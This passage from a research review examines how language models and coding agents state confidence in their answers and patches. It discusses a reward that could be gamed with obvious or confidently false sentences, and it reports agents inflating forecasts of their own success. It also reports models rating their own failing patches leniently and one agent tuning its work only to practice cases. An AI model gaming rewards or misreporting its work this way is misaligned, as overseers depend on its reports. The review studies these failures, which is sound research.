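where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a version, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before DPO, and $\beta$ limits how far the model drifts. Because the sentences are identical, the model can lower the loss only by making the right scores more likely than the wrong ones. If the right score is 9, the loss treats an 8 and a 0 as equally wrong.

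### Results on familiar and unfamiliar topics

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on fixed text. Each cell contains the Brier score, the calibration error (a version of ECE for partial ratings) and the rank correlation between scores and ratings, all in percent. Bios consists of biographies, and PopQA covers subjects such as cities, films and companies. The models were trained only on WildHallu.

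| Collection | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | DPO | LUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu | 10.8 / 6.0 / 9.1 | 9.1 / 15.2 / 51.1 | 5.7 / 2.5 / 57.0 | 6.0 / 5.0 / 60.4 | 14.5 / 21.5 / 56.8 |
| Bios | 20.9 / 24.1 / 1.2 | 16.6 / 25.8 / 56.0 | 8.5 / 4.2 / 64.7 | 9.0 / 7.3 / 65.6 | 20.0 / 29.5 / 63.8 |
| PopQA | 21.7 / 23.7 / 4.9 | 18.0 / 25.9 / 52.7 | 11.3 / 6.2 / 62.8 | 9.6 / 1.7 / 63.1 | 16.7 / 23.2 / 62.5 |

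The untrained model's scores are almost unrelated to the ratings, so it does roughly as well as a constant score would. On WildHallu, always stating the average rating would give a Brier score of about 0.10. With that estimate as the baseline, GRPO and DPO have skill scores of just over 0.4, SFT about 0.1, and LUQ about −0.4.

LUQ is a multisampling method that measures how well a sentence agrees with other answers to the same question. Its raw agreement score is not meant as a probability, and Zhang and colleagues don't rescale it. Rescaling would not change the ranking results, where GRPO does about as well as LUQ and DPO does slightly better. LoVeC has a clearer advantage in speed. With Gemma-2-9B, it processed the 792 WildHallu test questions about 20 times faster than LUQ because it writes each answer only once. The two methods also complement each other. On PopQA, averaging their scores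 raised the rank correlation from about 62.5% for either alone to 70.3%.

Transfer was less reliable for Gemma. Its calibration error on PopQA's fixed text was 18.1% after GRPO and 13.2% after DPO, compared with 15.1% for LUQ. On TriviaQA's short questions, the Llama model trained with DPO had an AUROC of 0.71, well below the 0.86 of *Rewarding Doubt*, though that method was trained on TriviaQA.

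### Why supervised training lags

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker SFT results to the method itself. As evidence, they list each model's most probable tokens for the next score. For a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the GRPO model's list runs 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0, while the SFT model's begins 10, 0, 1, 4, 8. For a false sentence about a language model, GRPO's list begins 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and SFT's begins 0, 10, 1, 4, 2. The DPO model's lists are mostly in order, with some irrelevant tokens mixed in.

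The SFT loss ignores numerical order. If the target is 10, it penalizes probability on 9 as much as probability on 0. But two sentences are little evidence, and a list that is out of numerical order isn't necessarily a mistake. If a sentence is probably either entirely true or entirely false, 10 and 0 should be the two most likely ratings.

A more serious problem may be that the model always writes the most likely score in these experiments. Suppose a sentence has a 60% chance of being rated 10 and a 40% chance of being rated 2. An ideal SFT model assigns those probabilities to the two scores and then writes 10, although the expected rating is 6.8. The logarithmic reward favours a score near 6.8. Averaging the SFT model's scores, weighted by their probabilities, would test whether this explains its overconfidence. Fan and colleagues found that the same averaging helped with written confidence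 in code. Writing the most likely score can't be the whole explanation, because in theory DPO also favours the most likely rating, and it is much less overconfident than SFT in the main results.

Recalibration after training could also remove much of SFT's disadvantage. Perfect recalibration would lower its Brier score to about 6.8% or less on WildHallu, close to GRPO's 5.7%, and to about 11.3% on PopQA, the same as GRPO's. But recalibration requires labelled sentences from each new collection, because SFT's calibration error varies from 15% on WildHallu to 26% on the other two. GRPO stays fairly well calibrated on all three without new labels.

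The source of the labels matters as well. In the main comparison, SFT and DPO learn from GPT-4o's ratings, while GRPO learns from Llama's. Zhang and colleagues also trained SFT and DPO on Llama's ratings. These are the results on WildHallu's fixed text, in the same format as before:

| Fact-checker used in training | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.1 / 15.2 / 51.1 | 6.0 / 5.0 / 60.4 | – |
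| Llama-3-8B | 8.2 / 9.0 / 49.6 | 7.2 / 9.8 / 58.0 | 5.7 / 2.5 / 57.0 |

With Llama's labels, DPO is no better calibrated than SFT, but it still ranks sentences much better. GRPO is the only method that is well calibrated with the weaker fact-checker.

Replacing the usual SFT loss with a regression loss on the score made every measure worse, which Zhang and colleagues take as further evidence of SFT's limits. That seems too strong, because supervised losses worked well in CREDO and ConfTuner, which read the confidence from token probabilities in other ways. LoVeC shows that RL beats plain imitation of ratings, but it is weaker evidence about supervised training in general.

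### A reward for saying easy things

Zhang and colleagues see it as an advantage of RL that the model can change its sentences as well as its scores. This freedom also creates a risk. For a true-or-false sentence with probability $p$ of being true, an honest score has an expected logarithmic penalty of

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This is zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and highest at $p=0.5$. The model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out an uncertain birth year and writing something obvious. With the published code, which adds up to 1.5 points for a factually correct sentence, the expected rewards are:

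| Sentence | Score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously true | 10 | 33.1 |
| Obviously false | 0 | 31.6 |
| 90% likely to be true | 9 | 30.9 |
| 50% likely to be true | 5 | 27.7 |

Obvious truths get the highest reward, but an obvious falsehood with a confidence score of 0 still gets more than a fact the model is 90% sure of. The reward is therefore open to the kind of hacking that Tan and colleagues describe.

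The paper mentions an additional reward for informativeness, but the printed code contains only the small bonus for correctness and a penalty of 30 for a missing or malformed score. Neither discourages vague but true sentences.

The model doesn't seem to have exploited this. On WildHallu, answers averaged 134 words and a factuality of 0.72 before training, 131 words and 0.73 after GRPO, and 134 words and 0.74 after DPO. A large shift towards obvious truths should have raised factuality by more than that, and deliberate falsehoods should have lowered it. The researchers also read 100 answers per RL method and found no repetition loops or copied prompts. They did not count the specific facts in each answer, which would be the most direct check. The problem can't affect the fixed-text results, because the model doesn't choose the sentences there.

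Training was also short, and GRPO includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. A longer run could turn out differently.

### When the fact-checker is wrong

To check GPT-4o's ratings, two people rated 312 sentences from 50 answers. The average of their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's, and their individual ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with each other. This is good agreement on how the sentences rank, but a rank correlation can't show whether GPT-4o was consistently too harsh or too lenient.

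A model trained on faulty ratings learns to predict the faults. If the fact-checker gives the opposite verdict on 10% of sentences at random, the best confidence for a statement with probability $p$ of being true is

$$0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.8p,$$

so even a certain truth should get only 0.9. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If the search results rarely cover obscure people, the fact-checker may mark true sentences about them as unsupported, and the model learns to doubt them.

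GPT-4o also supplies the ratings for the final test. The SFT and DPO models were trained on ratings from GPT-4o too, so some of their apparent calibration could come from imitating its rating patterns. The GRPO model was trained on Llama's ratings, which makes its good result under GPT-4o more convincing. Other researchers avoid fallible judges by choosing tasks with exactly known answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), for example, uses such tasks to assess confidence in single facts, lines or whole outputs.

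### Confidence in separate claims

A sentence can contain several claims. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, have Llama-3.1-8B reason about a question and then list its claims with a confidence for each. They first train the model to write relevant claims that someone could check, then compare ways of training the confidence. These are the results on FactBench, a set of questions that call for long factual answers:

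| Further training | Correct claims | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| GRPO for correctness and confidence together | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| GRPO for confidence only | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| DPO for confidence only | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO for confidence, then GRPO for correctness | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

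Training answers and confidences together with GRPO led to severe overconfidence, with about 95% of the confidences above 0.9. Liu and Wang argue that answers to the same question differ so much in their claims that these differences obscure the training signal for confidence. Their basic joint reward gives each claim one point if it is correct, plus one minus the Brier penalty, minus a constant. At a confidence of 0.9, replacing a wrong claim with a right one raises the reward by 1.80, while lowering the confidence in the wrong claim to 0.1 raises it by only 0.80. DPO avoids this problem because the two versions of an answer it compares contain the same claims.

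The two studies partly agree, although this result seems to contradict LoVeC's success with GRPO. In both, GRPO improved calibration, and DPO was better at ranking fixed text or claims. But LoVeC's GRPO also improved ranking, perhaps because its reward gives far less weight to correctness. The reward also uses a logarithmic score, which had a calibration error of 2.5%, against 8.7% for a quadratic score, when Zhang and colleagues compared them.

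Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC than on the Brier score. All five versions in the table have worse Brier scores than they would get by always giving the overall share of correct claims as their confidence, with skill scores between about −0.2 and −0.5. A user would have to recalibrate the stated confidences before reading them as probabilities.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly train sentence-level confidence to match how consistently the model repeats a statement when it answers again, rather than whether the statement is true. A model that always gives the same wrong date should then state high confidence in it. Their method also has the model predict how faithful its scores are in this sense, and gives extra weight to good answers for which this prediction was accurate.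 For Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with ordinary RL and to 0.84 with the new method. But the new method's confidence matched the facts less well, with a Brier score of 0.26 compared with 0.20 after ordinary RL.

### Learning step confidence from the final answer

The methods so far need a verdict on every sentence or claim. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this requirement in mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes a solution in steps and gives a confidence for each step. The method combines these into one confidence for the whole solution and applies RLCR's reward, so the only verdict needed is whether the final answer is right.

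One version multiplies the step confidences. Ten steps at 0.8 give $0.8^{10}\approx0.11$, which can be a suitable confidence for a wrong solution even though each step's confidence is far too high. The other version takes the minimum, so for the same overall confidence, at least one step has to be at 0.11. Wu and colleagues expect this to put the low score on the step most likely to be wrong.

The reward doesn't require that, however. It depends only on the lowest number, so a model that always put its doubt on the last step would earn just as much. The results are hard to interpret for the same reason. On 100 very difficult problems, with GPT-5 judging the steps, AUROC rose from 0.62 without training to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the minimum. In the minimum version, about 38% of the solutions and 54% of the steps were correct. If correct solutions contain no wrong steps, and all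 solutions have equally many steps, giving every step its whole solution's confidence would already produce an AUROC of about

$$\frac{0.38}{0.54}\times0.86+\frac{0.16}{0.54}\times0.5\approx0.75,$$

where 0.86 is the AUROC for whole solutions. Most of the 0.79 could therefore come from recognizing bad solutions rather than bad steps. Comparing steps within the same wrong solution would settle this.

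Wu and colleagues also examined the critic, a network that some RL methods train to predict at each token what the final reward will be. Its prediction fell when the model identified a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it, so the drop does not show where the error is.

### Supervised labels for steps and spans

Supervised training can produce useful local judgements when someone supplies the labels. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) check each reasoning step against search results and label it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then revises the answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. They then use SFT to train their model to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer.

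This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score for factuality and helpfulness from 61.5 to 71.8 across five sets of questions. RL with that score as its reward reached 68.0. Without the reliability labels, the supervised model averaged 67.8, so the labels account for about 4 of the 10 points. However, the labels are yes-or-no judgements and don't give a probability.

Results for shorter spans of text are mixed. In *HARPO* (2026), a hallucination detector trained only on whole-response rewards had an F1 of 44% for spans, and adding span-level training raised it to 50%. On question answering, SFT was still better, at 61% against 54%. *SOPO* (2026) suggests this is because a single reward has to cover whether the detector found the right boundaries, marked the whole error and judged the facts correctly. *SpanUQ* (2026) uses supervised training instead, with labels based on agreement between several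 samples. Its model finds claims and estimates the uncertainty of each in one pass. Like multisampling itself, these labels can't reveal an error that appears in every sample.

### The gap in code

Tuning language models to give line-level confidence for code is still at an early stage. Gros and Devanbu trained probes that left the language model unchanged, as did the probes in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, and their self-reflection method used only a prompt. *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification* (2026) comes closest to tuned line-level confidence. Its supervised method adds a small trainable component to a language model and labels every token in a file as buggy or not. No published work appears to use reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence in each line of code, though Zhang and colleagues name code generation as a possible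 extension of LoVeC.

It would be easiest to start by training a model on a fixed set of programs. Gros and Devanbu's minimal patches already provide labels for the lines, so the model could practise scoring the same programs repeatedly without new labels. If it wrote new programs during training, each failing one would need its own repair, which would take far more work than checking a sentence against search results.

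LoVeC's scale would also have to change. When 98% of lines are correct, an ordinary line should get 0.98, but the scale has no score between 0.9 and 1. Under the logarithmic reward, a 10 has a higher expected reward than a 9 only when a line is more than about 99% likely to be correct. The model would therefore do best to give an ordinary line a 9, the same score as a line with a 10% chance of being wrong.

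## Coding agents estimating whether their own patches work

A coding agent reads a repository, edits several files, runs commands and returns a patch. If the model hasn't been trained to give a confidence for each line, the obvious way to judge the patch is to ask the agent, or another copy of the same model, how likely the patch is to work. Most studies of these estimates use prompting alone and ask for one number for the whole patch.

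### Estimates before, during and after the work

The most detailed study is *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026). It uses 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software repositories. The changes average 107 lines in 4.1 files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

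A second agent, built on the same model as the first, then estimated the probability of success. It could read files, search the code and look through the version history, but it could not change or run anything. What else it had to go on depended on the stage:

- Before the attempt, it had only the task description and the unmodified repository.
- During the attempt, it had the first agent's actions up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the total steps.
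- After the attempt, it had the task description, the patch and the repository with the patch applied.

Some estimates made after the attempt used an ordinary review prompt, and others used a prompt that told the agent to look for bugs. The table gives the February 2026 results, with BSS values estimated from the Brier scores and success rates.

| Model (actual success) | Estimate | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE | BSS |
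|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | −0.5 |
| | After, ordinary review | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.8 |
| | After, bug hunt | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | −3.5 |
| | After, ordinary review | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | −2.8 |
| | After, bug hunt | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | −0.7 |
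| | After, ordinary review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | −0.8 |
| | After, bug hunt | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | −0.3 |

Every skill score is negative, so assuming the model's average success rate for every patch would be more accurate than using its estimates. The agents also overestimated their patches much more often than they underestimated them. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failing patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for working patches were below 30%.

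Gemini's ordinary reviews seem to have been nearly all-or-nothing. Suppose it had given 77% of the patches a confidence of 1 and the rest a confidence of 0, regardless of whether they worked. Its Brier score would then have been

$$0.77\times0.78+0.23\times0.22\approx0.65,$$

which is exactly the score it got.

### Does seeing the patch help?

All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures when reviewing the finished patch than when given only the task, even though the patch gave them more information. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the attempt (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's was 0.64 before (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67).

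Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three differences point the same way. They propose that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. But even if there were no real difference, the results from three independent models would all point the same way a quarter of the time, and these three were not fully independent because they worked on the same tasks. The safer conclusion is that seeing the patch brought no detectable benefit, which is still a concern because the patch contains whatever mistakes the agent made.

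An estimate made before the attempt, such as a probe read before any code is written, can only reflect the task's difficulty. Judging a patch also requires telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which may be a harder skill. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara tested the two separately on an agent with 7 billion parameters. Hathidara used reinforcement learning to train it to state, at each step of a text-based game or household task, how likely it was to eventually succeed. The trained agent recognized from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. The SWE-bench Pro results include only one attempt per model and task, so they can't show this difference.

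Predicting success in advance is also difficult on much shorter tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models whether they would solve each BigCodeBench task. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models did not generally predict better, except among the Claude models, where the more capable ones were less overconfident and had higher AUROC. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that no model could work out the solution before giving its estimate, so the results don't show how well these models predict success when they can think first.

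### Confidence during the work

An agent that could tell when it was failing could stop early or ask for help. In the February 2026 study, the reviewing agents became more doubtful as the work went on, but mostly regardless of the outcome. Each cell shows the mean estimate and the AUROC.

| Point in the run | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of steps | 67% / 0.53 | 87% / 0.49 | 58% / 0.62 |
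| 50% of steps | 63% / 0.51 | 80% / 0.64 | 37% / 0.52 |
| 75% of steps | 47% / 0.53 | 67% / 0.64 | 17% / 0.52 |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% / 0.58 | 77% / 0.51 | 61% / 0.55 |

Confidence fell over the course of 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. Claude's confidence fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed. A rule that stopped Claude when its confidence dropped sharply would therefore have ended a somewhat larger share of successful runs than of failed ones. Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.64, but with only 22 successes this could be chance.

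GPT's ECE was 0.19 at the 75% mark, less than half its value for the finished patch, because its average confidence had fallen closer to its success rate. GPT could barely distinguish successful attempts from failures at that point, with an AUROC of only 0.53. Claude's average confidence fell too far, to ten points below its success rate.

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern when they had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models work on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier benchmark, and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but it later fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on the tasks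 they failed too. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting than after the first step, and reasoning models had no advantage.

### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

An ordinary review prompt asks how likely a patch is to be correct, which may encourage a model to look for reasons to approve it. The bug-hunting prompt in the February 2026 study told the reviewer to search for edge cases, gaps and other ways the patch could fail before estimating how likely the patch was to work. This review took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary review.

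One of the patches was for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue whose search results were missing an identifier. The agent's patch added the identifier to the fields that the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer noted that this matched how the code treats similar identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug hunter traced the data further and found that `get_doc`, the function that prepares each result, would still leave the identifier out, which showed where the code needed fixing. Because of this, it gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

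Over all the patches, the bug hunt lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But a prompt that merely made the reviewer more pessimistic would have this effect too, because all three models were far too optimistic. What matters is whether confidence fell more for the failing patches:

| Model | Drop for working patches | Drop for failing patches | AUROC: ordinary / bug hunt |
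|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 / 0.64 |

GPT's confidence fell equally for good and bad patches, and its ECE fell by about as much as its average confidence. For Gemini and Claude, the bug hunt may have helped distinguish faulty patches from good ones, but neither difference is statistically significant ($p=0.18$ for Gemini and $0.09$ for Claude), so confirming them would take more tasks.

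Platt scaling lowers confidence with far less compute. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. This low ECE is little evidence that the estimates are useful, because it again results from bucket collapse. The AUROC is still 0.58, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, this AUROC limits BSS to about 0.02 even with perfect calibration. The calibration also may not hold on new tasks, because a success rate measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five percentage points.

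Choosing a method by its ECE can favour the one that ranks patches worse. Kaddour and colleagues also combined each model's estimates from before and after the attempt. For GPT, taking the lower of the two gave an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher one gave a worse ECE, 0.44, but an AUROC of 0.68, the highest in the study. The study used so few tasks that the 0.68 could be luck.

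### When lower confidence is useful by itself

Lowering all the estimates by the same amount can improve decisions even though it leaves AUROC unchanged. Suppose a model earns $1 for each task it solves and loses $1 for each one it fails, so it should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above 50%. It gives half the tasks 90% confidence and the other half 70%, but solves only 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. If it relies on these estimates, it attempts every task and earns nothing on average. Lowering both estimates by 30 points puts the second group below 50%, so the model attempts only the first group and earns an average of $0.20 per attempt.

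In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine such contracts in a row, chosen so that each model could solve about half of them. Each model saw the results of the contracts it accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down about half the offers, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made almost no profit. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, so their overconfidence was costing them money.

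### Do models go easy on their own patches?

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether favouritism might explain the high estimates in their February 2026 study, since each model had reviewed its own patches. They had GPT and Gemini rate each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT put the average chance of success at 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, whereas Gemini put it at 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. The researchers conclude that self-preference cannot explain the overconfidence.

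A simpler reading of the mixed result is that both reviewers preferred GPT's patches. GPT solved 35 of the 100 tasks and Gemini solved 22, so some preference was justified. A proper test for favouritism would compare ratings of the same patch with only its apparent author changed.

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models write patches for SWE-bench issues that a weaker model had failed to fix, then rate how correct the patches were. When the user supplied the patch in a new conversation, the ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated its patch in the same response, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch in the next turn. Discrimination got worse because ratings rose most for failing patches. When another model had written the patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99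 even if the conversation made them look like the rater's own.

In a related test with insecure patches, simply telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect on how leniently it judged the code. The leniency seems to depend on the model having just produced the code in the same conversation, so the easy remedy is to review the code in a new one.

This bias can't explain the overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro, where the reviewer always started afresh. It might help explain why confidence rose as the agent worked in one study and fell in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent and told it to watch for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

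An AUROC of 0.99 is far higher than any of the SWE-bench Pro values and is unlikely to carry over to harder tasks. Khullar and colleagues gave the model the relevant files and let it write the patch in one pass without running any code, so many of the failures may have been obvious. The correct fixes for SWE-bench issues are also public, and the models may have seen them in training.

### Models from late 2026

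More capable models are still too optimistic. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) reported results in November 2026 for fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, eight of them in software, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents can test their work on supplied cases, but their scores depend on hidden ones. Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable result, so agents forecast a score rather than a probability of success.

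After each run, the same model read the log and forecast the hidden score, with an interval that should contain the true score 80% of the time. Each of the fourteen models overestimated its score on average, by 13 to 40 points, with an overall mean of 21. The intervals contained the actual score in only 55% of runs. The score fell below the interval in 44% of runs and above it in about 1%.

The models' main error was underestimating how much worse their work would do on cases they had not seen. Scores on the supplied cases were 18 points higher than on the hidden ones, but the models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up a Python interpreter, but it optimized for the practice programs and measured speed only on those.

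Looking for weaknesses did not fix the inflated forecasts. The forecasting prompt included a note that the supplied and hidden cases differed and a question about the main risk. In half of the runs, the agent had already named a risk that its work would not generalize, yet its forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as for the others. Naming a possible problem is evidently different from finding out whether it is real, which the bug hunter did with the OpenLibrary patch.

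The forecasts were better for ranking. Each model attempted every task eight times, which let Cole and colleagues compare attempts at the same task. Submitting the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of the improvement possible from always picking the best attempt, compared with 50% for choosing by the score on the supplied cases. The SWE-bench Pro study couldn't isolate this ability to rank attempts at the same task. But the logs contained many of the agents' own test results, so the forecasts may reflect those results more than any separate insight into the work.

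### Confidence in parts of a patch

Participants in the design study *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (June 2026) said that reviewers have to check all of an AI-written multi-file change carefully, because the model's confidence may vary widely between segments that look the same to the reviewer.

No published study appears to measure the calibration of an agent's confidence in each file or hunk (a block of adjacent changed lines). The closest work, *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), divides the task by requirement. In experiments from October 2026, Gemini models wrote and tested patches for 110 tasks, and a simulated reviewer then complained about one requirement. A hidden test determined whether the complaint was justified. For every model, confidence in the challenged requirement had a much lower Brier score than confidence in the whole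 patch.

Bui concludes that confidence is reliable for a requirement but not for a patch. However, the comparison may make requirement-level confidence look better than it is, because a patch fails if it misses any one requirement. Suppose 90% of requirements but only 30% of patches pass. A model with a constant confidence of 90% then has a Brier score of 0.09 on requirements and 0.57 on patches, although its confidence doesn't distinguish passes from failures in either case. Skill scores that use a separate base rate for each level would show how much of the improvement remains after accounting for the different pass rates.

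Models' confidence about individual requirements is also easy to disturb. In another of Bui's experiments, models rated whether a finished patch met each requirement, then received a complaint that named no failing case. Their confidence fell about as much for requirements the patch met as for those it didn't, similar to the effect of the bug-hunting prompt on GPT. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct approvals, but only 0.02% when they had recorded their judgements before reading the complaint and had a rule for using that record.

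Finding the fault in an agent's work is harder than rating whether the work meets a known requirement. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (September 2026) found that current models could not locate failures in long runs, including software engineering runs. Software agents often didn't notice their own mistakes, but they recovered because feedback from the environment exposed those mistakes.

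The minimal-patch method could supply labels for hunks, but omissions would have to be handled separately. The OpenLibrary patch changed one line, and that line was correct. The missing change belonged in a function the patch did not touch, so even perfect hunk scores would have given the reviewer no warning.

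## Whether repeated revision improves calibration

A model that assigns low confidence to its own patch can revise the patch and rate the new version, or it can rate the same patch again. The word "iteration" refers to both in the literature, and in some papers it also refers to researchers' work on improving a prompt or a training method.

Revision can change both the answer and the confidence, so calibration improves only if confidence ends up closer to accuracy. Re-rating the same answer can change only the confidence. Better prompts and training can improve confidence ratings even if the model rates each answer only once. Gros and Devanbu were referring to such improvements, not to asking GPT-4o to rate the same lines a second time, when they suggested that self-reflection could become competitive on complex code.

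### How revision can make calibration worse

Revision can worsen a model's calibration even when it improves its answers. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right with a mean confidence of 70%, and several rounds of revision raise its mean confidence to 90%. If accuracy stays at 60%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 30. If accuracy rises to 70%, the gap still grows to 20 points. Rising confidence does help a model that starts out underconfident. If 90% of its answers are right, raising its mean confidence from 70% to 85% shrinks the gap from 20 points to 5.

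Accuracy can stand still even when revision changes many answers. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes each round with two rates: the chance $k$ that the model keeps a right answer, and the chance $f$ that it fixes a wrong one. If $A_t$ is the accuracy after round $t$, then

$$A_{t+1}=kA_t+f(1-A_t).$$

When the rates stay the same from round to round, as the paper found they roughly do, accuracy moves towards

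$$A^*=\frac{f}{1-k+f}.$$

With $k=0.90$ and $f=0.15$, this limit is 0.60. At this limit, out of 100 answers, the model spoils 6 of the 60 right ones and fixes 6 of the 40 wrong ones in each round. A mean confidence above 60% is then too high, however many rounds the model has completed.

### Rounds of revision on exam questions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tracked accuracy and ECE over several rounds of revision on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer, and then answers again with the question, the old answer and the feedback in the prompt. The loop repeats with the new answer and uses no outside information. Confidence comes from the model's token probabilities.

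The two models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Some runs had the model write out its reasoning first, up to a limit of 128 or 512 tokens, and others used versions fine-tuned on examples of self-correction. The paper shows the results for each round as curves, which differ between the two models:

| Method | DeepSeek-distilled Llama | Llama 2 |
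|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | Accuracy dips, then rises; ECE stays high | Accuracy falls; highest ECE of this model's methods |
| Up to 512 tokens of reasoning | Accuracy rises over the rounds | Highest accuracy of this model's methods, but it falls in later rounds; lower ECE |
| Fine-tuned, plain prompting | Lowest accuracy and one of the highest ECEs | Better accuracy and ECE than without fine-tuning |

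Llama 2's late drop with long reasoning happened at least partly because the growing conversation reached the model's limit of 4,096 tokens.

Huang and colleagues conclude that repeated revision makes models overconfident. Their clearest evidence is that, for both models, high-confidence answers were less reliable in the fifth round than in the first. This can happen even when overall accuracy rises. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, 40 of them with high confidence. It gets 32 of those 40 right and 18 of the other 60. After revision, it has high confidence in 80 answers, and gets 52 of those right and 4 of the other 20. Overall accuracy has risen from 50% to 56%, but accuracy on the high-confidence answers has fallen from 80% to 65%.

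Token probabilities could rise in this loop even if the model has learned nothing. From the second round on, the prompt contains the previous answer, and language models tend to repeat text that is already in the prompt. The probability of an answer may then partly measure the model's tendency to repeat it.

The ECE values are suspiciously high. Llama 2's was at most 0.7, and the DeepSeek model's was higher. If all of this error is overconfidence, an ECE of 0.7 means that at most 30% of the answers were right, on questions where guessing gets 25%. Either the models did hardly better than chance in those runs, perhaps because the scoring program failed to find some of their answers, or part of the error wasn't overconfidence.

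Unreadable answers are a known problem in this kind of experiment. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that almost all of the apparent gains and losses from self-correction came from answers that the scoring program could read in only one of the two rounds. Among answers that were readable both times, revision made almost no difference to capable models and often harmed the smallest ones.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that unaided revision can inflate confidence. We can infer little from it about how much confidence would rise in a current model that revises a program. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a multiple-choice question gives a model little to check its answer against.

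### Recalibrating before, between or after revisions

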